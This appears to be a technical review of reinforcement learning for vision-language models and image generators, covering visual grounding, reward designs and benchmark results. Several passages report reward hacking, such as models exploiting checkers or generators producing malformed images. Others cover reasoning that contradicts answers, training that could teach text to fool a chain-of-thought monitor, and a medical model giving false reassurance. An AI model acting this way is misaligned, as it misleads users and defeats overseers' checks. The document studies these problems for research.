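The model trained with DAPO did slightly better without images than with them. Gao and colleagues conclude that these models have become "blind reasoners" that treat images as noise. Guessing doesn't explain the result, since blind retention after GRPO would be 0.90 even if chance were 25%. But the researchers don't report the untrained model's score without images, so the experiment can't show that training made the model less dependent on images.

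The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Ye and colleagues. On Geometry3K, the GRPO model from *Thinking with Deltas* scored 40.2% with diagrams and 37.8% with blank images. The 7-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained on Geometry3K fell from 48.3% to 12.5% when they replaced the diagrams with grey canvases. Different training data can't easily explain the discrepancy, because when they trained the same base model on ViRL39K, it scored at least 20 points higher with images than without on new questions from that dataset.

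An example in *Thinking with Deltas* raises a further doubt. The model was asked about a bar chart of sales in two shops. When given a blank image instead, it listed eight sales figures, all matching those it gave when shown the chart. Eight guesses would be unlikely to all match, although the researchers describe such figures as hallucinated. The question may have been in the model's earlier training data, or the model may have received some information about the chart. The match may also have arisen when the researchers used another model to shorten the responses for display. For these reasons, the experiments that remove images during training are better evidence about what reinforcement learning teaches.

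### Pairs of images that differ in one fact

Benchmark accuracy depends on reading the image and on everything else a question requires. To test visual grounding more directly, Ye and colleagues generated pairs of images that differ in one visual fact, so the same question has a different answer for each image.

In one pair, a coordinate plot has eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. In the first image, the lowest point is K8 at (-1, -1), so the answer is -1. In the second, K8 has moved to (6, -1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6. Pair accuracy counts the pair as correct only if the model answers both images correctly:

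$$\text{PairAcc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, and $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ are 1 if the model is right on the first and second image of pair $j$ and 0 if it is wrong. A model that ignores the image and always answers -1 would get one of the two K8 questions right, which is 50% by ordinary accuracy. Its pair accuracy would be zero. This holds for any model that gives one fixed answer to each question, however well it guesses.

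The researchers built 600 pairs in which the question names a point and the model must find it and read its coordinate. In another 300 pairs, a mark on the plot shows the model where to look, so it only has to read the value. They then tested the 3-billion-parameter models from the Geometry3K experiment.

| Shown during training | Reading a marked value | Finding a named point |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.0% | 45.5% |
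| Real diagrams | +14.3 points | +1.8 points |
| No image | +10.8 points | -1.3 points |
| Grey canvases | +13.8 points | -2.8 points |

Training improved the model's reading of marked values by almost the same amount whether it used real diagrams or grey canvases. It hardly changed the model's ability to find a named point, even with real diagrams. The model therefore improved on the geometry benchmark without getting measurably better at locating things in a picture.

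The results are somewhat more encouraging for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. Training on real diagrams raised its pair accuracy on named points by 3.5 percentage points on the original test and 3.8 on a newly generated copy. Training on grey canvases raised it by 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points, gains too small to distinguish from zero. The model thus seems to have learned something about finding points from the real images, but the advantage over training on grey canvases was about 14 pairs out of 600 on the original test, based on one run of each kind.

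### Grounding lost in a long run

With longer training, a model can get worse at finding a named point. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on real diagrams for 400 steps in two independent runs, this time updating the vision encoder too.

| Step | Geometry3K, first run | Geometry3K, second run | Named points, first run | Named points, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
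| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.9% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

After training, both models were far better than the untrained model at geometry problems but worse at finding a named point. The researchers call this grounding corrosion. The loss is modest, at 4 to 5 points, but it appeared in both runs and exceeds the uncertainty from the choice of pairs.

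Almost all of the benchmark gain came in the first 100 steps. The next 300 steps added 0.5 points in one run and 2.5 in the other, while pair accuracy fell by 7.0 and 5.2. In the first run, 137 of the 601 answers switched between right and wrong from step 100 to step 400, for a net gain of only three correct answers.

The cause is not yet known. Unlike the 100-step experiment, these runs updated the encoder, used unfiltered questions and added a format reward. They also lasted longer, and any of these differences could have contributed. An obvious next experiment would be to repeat the long run with a frozen encoder, because other developers have also reported trouble when they updated the encoder during reinforcement learning.

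In the shorter runs, each of the three models trained on grey canvases failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, including 39 that all three failed. The models usually gave the same wrong answer too, most often 1 where the correct answer was -1. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes, so the grey canvases can't be the only cause. Training may strengthen certain answering tendencies, such as favouring positive numbers, which then override what the model reads from the plot. Ye and colleagues don't test this explanation.

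### Medical images

Misreading an image matters more in medicine, where it can delay treatment. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks. One version had no medical training, one had gone through RLVR on medical text, and one had gone through RLVR on medical images with questions. The researchers asked each question with the correct image, with a blank image, and with an image from another question in the same benchmark.

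They define image sensitivity as the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when they swap the image.

| Version | Accuracy with the correct image | Image sensitivity | Accuracy lost when the image is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 48.2% | 12.7 points |
| RLVR on text | 56.2% | 50.0% | 10.5 points |
| RLVR on images and text | 58.8% | 39.8% | 10.0 points |

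Training on images and text made the model slightly more accurate but less sensitive to the image. It answered nine more of the 400 questions correctly, with accuracy rising on two benchmarks and falling on the other two. Sensitivity to the image fell by 34 questions, with declines on all four benchmarks.

Zafar and colleagues go too far when they infer that 60.2% of this model's answers ignore the image entirely. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both scans show a healthy liver, a model that uses the image should give the same answer twice. The measures also conflict on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. After training on images, sensitivity there fell from 43% to 29%, which implies that the model depends less on the image. But the accuracy lost when the image was swapped rose from 9 points to 17, which implies that it depends more.

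Results are easier to interpret on PMC-VQA, the benchmark closest to the training data. Accuracy with the correct image rose from 50% to 57%. It rose much more with a blank image, from 29% to 48%, and with the wrong image, from 25% to 44%. The model had become better at answering these questions without the relevant image. With 100 questions the exact figures are uncertain, but the gains without the correct image are too large to be due to chance.

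Such answers are dangerous because they can still sound like observations. About 70% of the image-trained model's responses made a claim about what the picture shows. In 60.9% of those responses, the answer stayed the same after the swap, compared with 54.5% for the model without medical training.

In one example, the researchers asked whether a liver was normal but replaced the abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray. The version trained on text produced an answer that acknowledged that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still described the liver's size and shape as normal. A doctor or patient who relied on that answer would be falsely reassured. The version trained on images correctly responded that the liver couldn't be judged from a chest X-ray, although this version had the lowest image sensitivity overall. The example shows a hazard, but one case can't establish which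 kind of training is safer.

### Tasks that require looking

The results so far might suggest that rewarding correct answers can't teach a model to look. Ye and colleagues show that it can if the questions leave no other way to earn the reward. They call their design rule visual resolvability. It has two conditions:

- The model must need the image to answer correctly.
- The task must be learnable, so that the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Otherwise a group of responses contains no contrast between right and wrong for GRPO to use.

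Both conditions can be measured before training. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each question with the image and 16 without it. If six are correct with the image and none without it, the image raises the success rate by 0.375, and the mix of right and wrong answers shows that the model still has something to learn.

They then generated 2,880 training questions about coordinate plots with 8 or 12 labelled points. Each question describes a point, for instance as the lowest. Half ask for one of the point's coordinates, and half ask for its label. The plots come in pairs like the one with K8. In a third of the pairs the described point moves, in another third a different point comes to fit the description, and in the rest the change doesn't affect the answer. Without the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 0.3% correctly. About 93% of the questions met both conditions.

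The researchers trained this model with ordinary GRPO and a reward for correctness and format. The test used new plots with 20 points, more than any training plot had, and scored each question separately.

| Training | Accuracy at finding and reading the described point |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| 30 steps with grey canvases | 39.3% |
| 30 steps with real plots and captions | 54.5% |
| 30 steps with real plots | 74.6% |
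| 100 steps with real plots | 87.5% |

The 30-step figures average three or four runs. In a second run of 100 steps, the model reached 89.5%. When the researchers replaced the test plots with grey canvases, the model trained on real plots had zero accuracy.

Blind training produced no gain here, unlike on Geometry3K, partly because a model shown grey canvases almost never answered correctly and so had little reward to learn from. The version with captions is a stronger test. It used the same plots, questions and reward, but each prompt also included a description of the plot that often contained the answer. By step 30, the models trained with and without captions were both answering about 98% of their training questions correctly, so their rewards were nearly identical. Yet the model with captions gained only 12 points on the test questions, compared with 32 for the model that had to read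 the plot.

The reward was also a poor guide to progress within a run. It exceeded 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on new plots with 12 and 20 points kept rising until step 75, so stopping when the reward levelled off would have missed much of the improvement.

The vision encoder and projector stayed frozen, so each plot produced the same visual tokens before and after training. The language model had learned to make better use of information it was already receiving. The skill carried over to the older test with named points, where pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8% after 100 steps. At step 30, training on real plots had added 16.2 percentage points on that test, while training on grey canvases had added 0.2.

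### The limits of synthetic plots

Training only on these plots damaged other abilities, so the researchers mixed the plots with ordinary questions from ViRL39K. They tried different proportions, running each once for 30 steps.

| Share of synthetic plots | Described points, 20-point plots | New ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.0% | 50.9% |
| None | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| One third | 74.5% | 51.9% |
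| Two thirds | 74.0% | 52.2% |
| All | 80.0% | 41.9% |

These figures come from a different set of 20-point plots, so the untrained score differs slightly from the earlier one. A mixture with one third synthetic plots kept most of the gain in finding points without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions, although it improved that accuracy less than training on ordinary questions alone would have. The accuracy of the model trained only on plots fell from 64.0% to 32.5% on the multiple-choice questions and from 68.2% to 53.2% on MathVista.

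The visual skill was narrow. On marked plots drawn in another style, pair accuracy rose by at most 5.3 points after 100 steps. In an experiment with a different synthetic dataset, the models became better at reading marked values but not at finding named points. The main training results cover only two sizes of one model family, although the 3-billion-parameter version also improved. Ye and colleagues present coordinate plots as a controlled test and leave photographs and other natural images to later work.

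Moving to natural images will be difficult because a program can move K8 and compute the new answer exactly, but it can't move a tumour in a patient's scan and guarantee that everything else still looks right. Choosing existing questions that seem to need their images isn't enough either. GPT-5-mini selected physics problems on that basis, and they still allowed large blind gains. Developers would have to measure how often a model succeeds without the image, and they might find that few questions in many medical datasets pass this test. Some researchers instead keep their existing questions and change the training objective, or reward the visual evidence a model cites.

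## Rewards that check visual evidence and reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer can give full reward to a response with wrong reasoning. If a model writes that the 2017 bar is the tallest in the sales chart but then answers 2019, it gets full reward as long as 2019 matches the reference. A model that makes up a height for every bar and happens to answer 2019 gets the same reward. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the reasoning arrives at X = -11 but the final answer is 10, and the response is accepted when the reward depends on the answer alone.

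Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, explain the problem by splitting a response $o$ into a description of the image, $p$, and the reasoning that follows, $r$:

$$\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)=\log\pi_\theta(p\mid q,I)+\log\pi_\theta(r\mid p,q)$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces the description even if it is false, and the reasoning even if it ignores the description. An extra reward for accurate descriptions would discourage false ones, but the model could still ignore its own description. The formula is also simplified, because it leaves the image out of the second term. A vision-language model can attend to the visual tokens at every step, so its answer may depend on details missing from its description.

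Ordinary training seems to improve reasoning much more than perception. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, sorted a model's mistakes on WeMath, a test of visual mathematics, before and after training it with GRPO. After training, the model made far fewer errors of logic and calculation but misread images almost as often as before.

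### A term that rewards dependence on the image

Wang and colleagues, who traced 67% of a GRPO-trained model's mistakes to misread pictures, change the training objective itself. Their method, perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO), computes the probability of each sampled response twice, once with the intact image and once with 60% of its patches masked at random. Training then maximises

$$J_{\text{PAPO}}=J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})\big)$$

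The added term, weighted by $\gamma$, measures how much the model's output probabilities change when most of the image is hidden. It encourages a larger change, unlike GRPO's usual KL penalty, which keeps the two sets of probabilities it compares close together.

The researchers estimate the term as $x-\log x-1$, where $x$ is the probability with the intact image divided by the probability with the masked one. If masking lowers the probability of the answer "2019" from 0.6 to 0.2, $x$ is 3 and the term is 0.90. If masking makes no difference, the term is 0. The term doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the model still has to learn to answer correctly from the ordinary reward.

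The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL models trained on ViRL39K.

| Model and training | All tests | Tests that depend most on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| 3B, PAPO | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 54.1% |
| 7B, GRPO without its KL penalty | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| 7B, PAPO | 61.7% | 59.4% |

In a hand-sorted sample of errors, PAPO reduced errors from misreading images by 30.5%. Its benchmark gains are less impressive. For the 7-billion-parameter model, removing GRPO's KL penalty was enough to achieve most of the overall improvement. About three quarters of PAPO's gain on the image-dependent tests came from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

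The PAPO paper's largest relative gain in the overall average, 17.5%, comes from comparing PAPO with a DAPO run that collapsed late in training. Zhang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks, four of which the PAPO paper had also used. The DAPO version of PAPO averaged 44.4%, slightly below DAPO's 45.1%. The GRPO version still beat GRPO, 45.8% to 44.2%.

The added term has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it without reading images any better. With $\gamma$ at 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell to 34.4%. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02, a weight that worked well for the smaller model, and began to insert unrelated words into its reasoning. As a model began to collapse, its outputs became more random with both the intact and the masked image, and more tokens exceeded GRPO's clipping limit.

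Penalising randomness under both images prevented the collapse at a weight of 0.02. A stronger KL penalty also worked but produced a smaller gain. At 0.04, even the randomness penalty did not prevent the collapse. Blacking out the whole image made the collapse happen sooner. Developers who use PAPO therefore need to tune its weight for each model size, in addition to running the extra pass over every response.

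### Three ways to check what the model saw

PAPO rewards a model for being sensitive to the image, but such a model can still misread it. Three other methods, PEARL, Argos and Perceval, compare the model's observations with the image or with reference answers. PEARL is from Zhang and colleagues. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe Argos, a Microsoft Research system, in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present Perceval in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*.

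| Method | What it examines | Score | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Separate answers to simple questions about the image | Share of correct answers | Trains the model on these questions and scales the advantage of its main response |
| Argos | Objects the response points to, and its reasoning | Share of points on the right object, plus a rating of the reasoning | Adds to the reward if the final answer is correct |
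| Perceval | Each statement about the image in the response | A list of false statements | Lowers the advantage of the tokens in those statements |

**PEARL.** GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes a checklist for each training question. For the sales chart, it might ask how many bars there are and how high the 2019 bar is. The model answers the whole list five times without reasoning first, and a program computes the average share of correct answers, $\bar R_p$. If this is 0, training skips the main question. Otherwise, the advantage of each main response becomes

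$$A'=A\times\min(\bar R_p,\,0.5)$$

With four checklist questions and five attempts, one correct answer out of 20 is enough to open the gate, though the advantage then shrinks to a twentieth of its normal size. A model that gets half of the checklist wrong receives the same weight as one that gets everything right.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 47.9% on the six benchmarks after PEARL, compared with 44.2% after GRPO. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 56.0% after PEARL and 54.6% after GRPO. GRPO lowered the average of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B from 62.0% to 61.1%, while PEARL raised it to 63.5%. The paper's abstract reports a 6.6-point gain over GRPO on MathVerse, but the results table shows a gain of 4.4 points.

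Most of the benefit probably comes from practice at reading images. When the researchers kept the gate but stopped training the model on the checklist, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 44.8%. A longer checklist based on detailed image descriptions scored 45.5%, also worse than the one based on the original question.

The model answers the checklist separately from the main question, so it can report a height of 52 in one response and use 25 in the other. Some checklist questions may also be answered by the text of the original question. Developers could find these by checking which ones the model can answer without the image. Writing the checklists requires a commercial model, and every question needs two sets of responses. Even so, skipping hopeless questions kept total training time below DAPO's.

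**Argos.** In this method, the response itself gives coordinates for the objects it mentions. A detection model looks for each named object, a segmentation model traces its outline, and the point scores 1 if it falls inside. For videos, other models check whether the event the response describes happens at the stated time. A larger model rates the reasoning by how probable it makes the final answer. With $R_{\text{point}}$ for the points and $R_{\text{reason}}$ for the reasoning, a correct answer earns

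$$R=\frac{1+R_{\text{point}}+0.1\,R_{\text{reason}}}{2.1}$$

Accurate points add no reward when the answer is wrong. A correct answer still earns about 0.5 when all its points miss, so training will often reinforce it if many other responses in the group are wrong.

Tan and colleagues report that pointing accuracy fell quickly when they rewarded only the answer, even though the model had first learned to point from examples. Argos prevented much of this decline, but its effect on other benchmarks was small. In an experiment with about 1,500 training examples, removing both extra scores lowered results on seven of eight tests by 0.4 to 2 points and raised the eighth by 0.6. The larger gains in the paper's main tables also reflect SFT on examples with coordinates.

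The model chooses which objects to point to, so it could hack the reward. It could earn a full score by pointing to one large, obvious object and leaving out the difficult ones. A point inside the 2019 bar shows that the model found the bar, but the model may still misstate its height. Argos needs several other models during training, and the policy may learn to exploit their mistakes.

**Perceval.** A process reward model scores the steps of a response instead of only its end. Perceval does this for perception. It reads the image, the question and the response, and copies out any statement that the image contradicts. Min and colleagues trained it on judgements from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. During reinforcement learning, each token in a copied statement gets a lower advantage:

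$$A'_t=A-\alpha\lvert A\rvert$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which changes an advantage of 1.07 to 0.96 and one of -0.27 to -0.30. A false statement in a successful response is therefore still reinforced at 90% of the normal strength. A larger penalty would discourage it more, but with $\alpha$ at 0.3 the 3-billion-parameter model did worse on V*, a test of finding small objects in detailed photographs, than it did with ordinary GRPO. Min and colleagues think this happened because each copied statement also contains harmless words, which receive the same penalty.

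At the chosen setting, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on V* rose from 80.1% to 83.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 84.3% to 86.4%. V* has only 191 images, so these gains are six and four more correct answers, respectively. The researchers applied Perceval only to perception questions, but both models also improved on mathematics. The smaller model improved on charts too, while the larger one lost 0.7 points.

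The researchers looked for reward hacking by tracking the share of responses in which Perceval found a false statement. The share fell and then levelled off. They argue that it would have kept falling if the model were learning to deceive Perceval. But the share could also level off after the model had learned which errors Perceval misses or started making vaguer statements. Checks by people or a different model would be more convincing.

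### Ranking answers that are already correct

Jia and colleagues address contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. A judge model reads each response, works out which answer the reasoning supports, and compares it with the answer given. The researchers then define reliability-conditioned accuracy as

$$\text{RC-Acc}=\text{accuracy}-\text{share of answers that are correct but inconsistent}$$

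If a model answers 54 of 100 questions correctly but contradicts its own reasoning in 6 of those 54, its RC-Acc is 48%.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL with several rewards and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | RC-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Reward for the answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
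| Adding a process reward model | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Adding a judge that scores each response alone | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Adding groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but inconsistent answers increased by almost as much. RC-Acc peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps and then declined. The share of all responses, right or wrong, that were inconsistent rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. On multiple-choice questions, the reasoning often ended with one option while the final answer gave the letter of another.

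Groupwise ranking starts with the ordinary answer check. A judge then compares all the correct responses to a question and ranks them by their reasoning, with ties allowed. With $K$ correct responses, one that ranks above $b$ others and ties with $c$ gets the score

$$s=\frac{b+c/2}{K-1}$$

The program subtracts the average score and adds the result to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table shows a group of eight responses, four of them correct.

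| Response | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, best reasoning | 1 | 1.5 | 1.79 |
| Correct, tied in the middle (two responses) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Correct, weakest reasoning | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong (four responses) | none | 0 | -0.89 |

The lowest-ranked correct response is not reinforced. If all eight responses are correct, ordinary GRPO gets no learning signal from the group. Ranking still provides one unless the judge declares a complete tie, so the question remains useful for training. However, the judge's opinion alone can then make a correct response less likely.

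The judge needs one call per group instead of one per response, and its rewards varied 38% less when the researchers repeated the scoring. The judge is gpt-oss-20b, a text model that does not receive the image, so it can rank a coherent account of an invented chart as highly as a coherent account of the real one. RC-Acc has the same limitation because it measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning matches the image.

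The choice of training data also affects consistency. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems, its accuracy on the image benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and inconsistency among all responses fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. A comparable run on ViRL reached 52.9% accuracy but raised inconsistency to 8.2%. The GSM8K result shows that rewarding only the answer need not make reasoning less consistent. The comparison doesn't show that images cause the inconsistency, because the two datasets differ in other ways too.

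### Attention that fades during long reasoning

A model produces each token from the image, the question and everything it has already written, and its attention weights indicate how much it draws on each. As the response grows, the image's share of attention tends to fall, which researchers call visual forgetting. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tracked accuracy as the reasoning progressed and found that longer reasoning improves logical inference but makes perception less accurate. The problem was less apparent in early vision-language models because they gave short answers.

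Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, measured the decline in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image on four benchmarks that depend on images. Attention rose briefly at the start and then decreased. The ratio of attention late in a response to attention early in it averaged 0.68 for correct responses and 0.53 for incorrect ones.

This difference doesn't prove that fading attention causes mistakes. Hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning and more errors, so they could lower both accuracy and the ratio. Some decline is also reasonable, because a model that has copied the bar heights into its response can compare them without looking back at the chart. But if it copied a height wrongly and never checks the chart again, its comparison may be wrong too.

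Their remedy, VGPO, estimates how visual each token is by comparing the model's internal state at that token with its average internal state over the image. It increases the scores of the most visual tokens in the second half of the response, and then adjusts the advantage:

$$A'_t=A\,(1+\psi_t)(1+\phi)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is positive for tokens that are more visual than the rest of the response, and $\phi$ is positive for responses that are more visual than the rest of the group. If $\psi_t$ is 0.3 and $\phi$ is 0.2, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.56. An advantage of -1 becomes -1.56, so the method also discourages visual tokens more strongly when the answer is wrong.

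VGPO averaged 66.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 63.8% for DAPO, and 63.3% on image-dependent tests, compared with 59.6%. As with PAPO, most of the gain on image-dependent tests came from a counting test, where the score rose from 85.5% to 95.5%. After training, the model paid more attention to the image throughout its responses. VGPO takes the least compute of these methods because it needs no other model and no second pass with a masked image.

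The method is sensitive to its settings, however. Boosting visual tokens throughout the response, instead of only in the second half, gave an overall average of 53.5%, below DAPO's 62.2%. The researchers also acknowledge that the last steps of a solution may be pure calculation, where looking at the image doesn't help. A policy could raise its score by mentioning visible things more often, much as the keyword reward in Yao's experiments encouraged models to list objects.

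### Whether a monitor can trust the reasoning

A doctor who reads a model's account of a scan, or a developer who looks for signs of bad behaviour, treats the reasoning as evidence of how the model reached its answer. That evidence is weak when training rewards only the answer, as the rise in contradictions shows. Rewarding the reasoning makes contradictions rarer, but the remaining text is harder to interpret.

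A contradiction is useful to a monitor because it is a sign that the answer came from something other than the stated reasoning. Groupwise ranking can remove contradictions by teaching the model either to follow its reasoning to the answer or to write reasoning that suits an answer it would have given anyway. Accuracy rose along with consistency in Jia's experiment, which suggests that some of the improvement was real. But the judge would reward both kinds of change, and a monitor who reads only the text could not tell them apart.

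Checks against the image give a monitor more evidence, because a person can look at the 2019 bar and see whether its height is 52. But even a true statement may have played no part in the answer. Lu and colleagues try to address this by adding a few responses from a stronger model to each group, so that the policy can learn to reason from an observation to a conclusion. These responses are better examples to follow, but their reward still depends only on the final answer.

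A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning. Researchers could stop a response halfway, change the stated height of the 2019 bar from 52 to 25, and let the model continue. If it gives the same answer without correcting the number, it probably wasn't relying on it. They could also change the bar in the image and see whether the description and the answer change together. Running these tests before and after training with each reward would show whether the reward made the reasoning more informative or only more convincing.

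A checker such as Perceval is less useful for monitoring a policy after it has been used to train that policy, because training can reward errors that the checker misses. Developers could keep a separate checker out of training, preferably one trained on different judgements, since models trained on the same judgements are likely to miss the same mistakes.

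## Reinforcement learning for image and video generators

A text-to-image generator turns a prompt such as "a photo of four giraffes" into a picture. Many pictures would fit the prompt, so there is no reference answer, and usually there is no written reasoning to check. Developers still train generators with GRPO, but they first have to describe image generation as a series of choices with known probabilities.

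### Denoising as a series of decisions

Most image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. A diffusion model, the older type, learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to pictures. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) was one of the first papers to treat each step as a decision. Its method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), uses these definitions:

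- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image.
- The action is the slightly cleaner image that the model produces next.
- The policy is the probability that the model gives to that next image.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when a program scores the finished picture.

Training then makes every step that led to a high-scoring picture more likely, using clipping like PPO's. Newer methods treat generation the same way but compare several pictures generated from the same prompt, as GRPO does.

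All steps in generating a picture share one final score. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, points out that early steps settle the picture's layout and late steps refine its details, yet both receive the same advantage. If a picture has the right number of giraffes but blurred faces, the final score doesn't show which steps went wrong. DenseGRPO, one method the survey describes, predicts the finished picture from each intermediate one and scores the prediction. A step that raises the predicted score from 0.5 to 0.7 gets credit for 0.2.

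### Adding randomness to a flow model

Many recent generators use flow matching. Training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and the model learns to predict the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted velocity backward to $t=0$.

Suppose one value is 0.8 in the clean picture and -0.4 in the noise. Halfway through, at $t=0.5$, the value is 0.2 and its velocity is -1.2. A step to $t=0.4$ changes the value to 0.32. The step involves no randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture.

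Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, identify two problems with this. GRPO needs the probability of each step, which is expensive to compute for a deterministic sampler. The model also explores too little, because its pictures differ only through their starting noise. Their solution adds fresh noise at every step. For a step of size $\delta$ towards the clean picture, the new rule is

$$x_{t-\delta}=x_t-\delta\left[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v\big)\right]+\sigma_t\sqrt{\delta}\,\epsilon,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

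where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v$ is the model's estimate of the original noise. The rule removes a little more of this old noise to make room for the new, so the pictures at each noise level follow the same overall distribution as before. With $a$ at 0.7, the value in the example now comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.22. The training program can compute the probability of any value from that distribution directly.

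With the noise level $a$ at 0.1, the reward improved slowly. Raising it to 0.7 sped up training, but much larger values degraded the images and the reward fell to zero. Liu and colleagues also made training more than four times as fast by cutting the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10. They still used 40 steps to generate the final images.

### Models that draw with tokens

Some generators, such as Janus-Pro, generate an image as a sequence of tokens, as a language model generates text. *FocusDiff* (2025) treats each token as a decision and applies GRPO to the sequence. The model already samples its tokens at random, so GRPO requires no change to the sampler.

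Masked generators start with every token hidden and fill in several at a time, in any order. In *Reinforcing the Generation Order of Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small module that chooses which tokens to fill in next. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions, the overall score rose from 0.49 to 0.51. The position score rose from 0.16 to 0.23, but the counting score fell from 0.31 to 0.25.

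### What the rewards measure

Hong, Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, sort image rewards into rough groups, including one for detectors. Text recognition, which other developers use, fits in that group.

| Reward | Examples | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | HPS, PickScore, ImageReward | How much people would like the picture for this prompt |
| Detection | Grounding DINO, text recognition | Whether requested objects or words appear |
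| Judgement by a vision-language model | ORM, UnifiedReward | Whether the picture matches the prompt, or its general quality |

Detection rewards follow fixed rules. Flow-GRPO's counting task divides the counting error by the requested number and subtracts the result from 1, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four gets 0.75. For text, the reward falls as the edit distance between the requested words and the words in the picture grows. *FocusDiff* breaks the prompt into questions, uses a vision-language model to score each from 0 to 1, and averages the scores.

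Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, on the detection rewards. Its GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at drawing requested text rose from 59% to 92%. The same detection program supplied the GenEval reward and graded the test, so the model could have learned to score well with that program without drawing more accurately. On another benchmark with different objects and relations, the texture score fell slightly, but the score for object positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, so at least part of the improvement was real.

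### Training on one reward at a time

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM as separate rewards, and also HPS and Grounding DINO together. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

Each reward mainly improved scores that measure something similar to it. HPS made colours vivid and then over-saturated, while prompt-matching scores fell. On the smaller model, the HPS run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM led the model to draw simple scenes centred on the requested object, which scored lower on preference and aesthetics. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier results, but the colours still looked unnatural.

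Under every reward, the model drew malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a universal form of reward hacking. Their evidence that training failed to remove these errors is stronger than their evidence that it caused them. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that checks whether pictures are faithful to reality, the smaller model scored 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 after training on the four reward settings. A reward that doesn't account for malformed hands provides no training signal to improve them, even if the model never learns to exploit the omission.

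The researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures to test whether rewards detect such errors. Each pair had one picture free of visible artifacts and one malformed picture. A tie counts as half a correct choice.

| Reward model | Prefers clean picture | Tie | Prefers malformed picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
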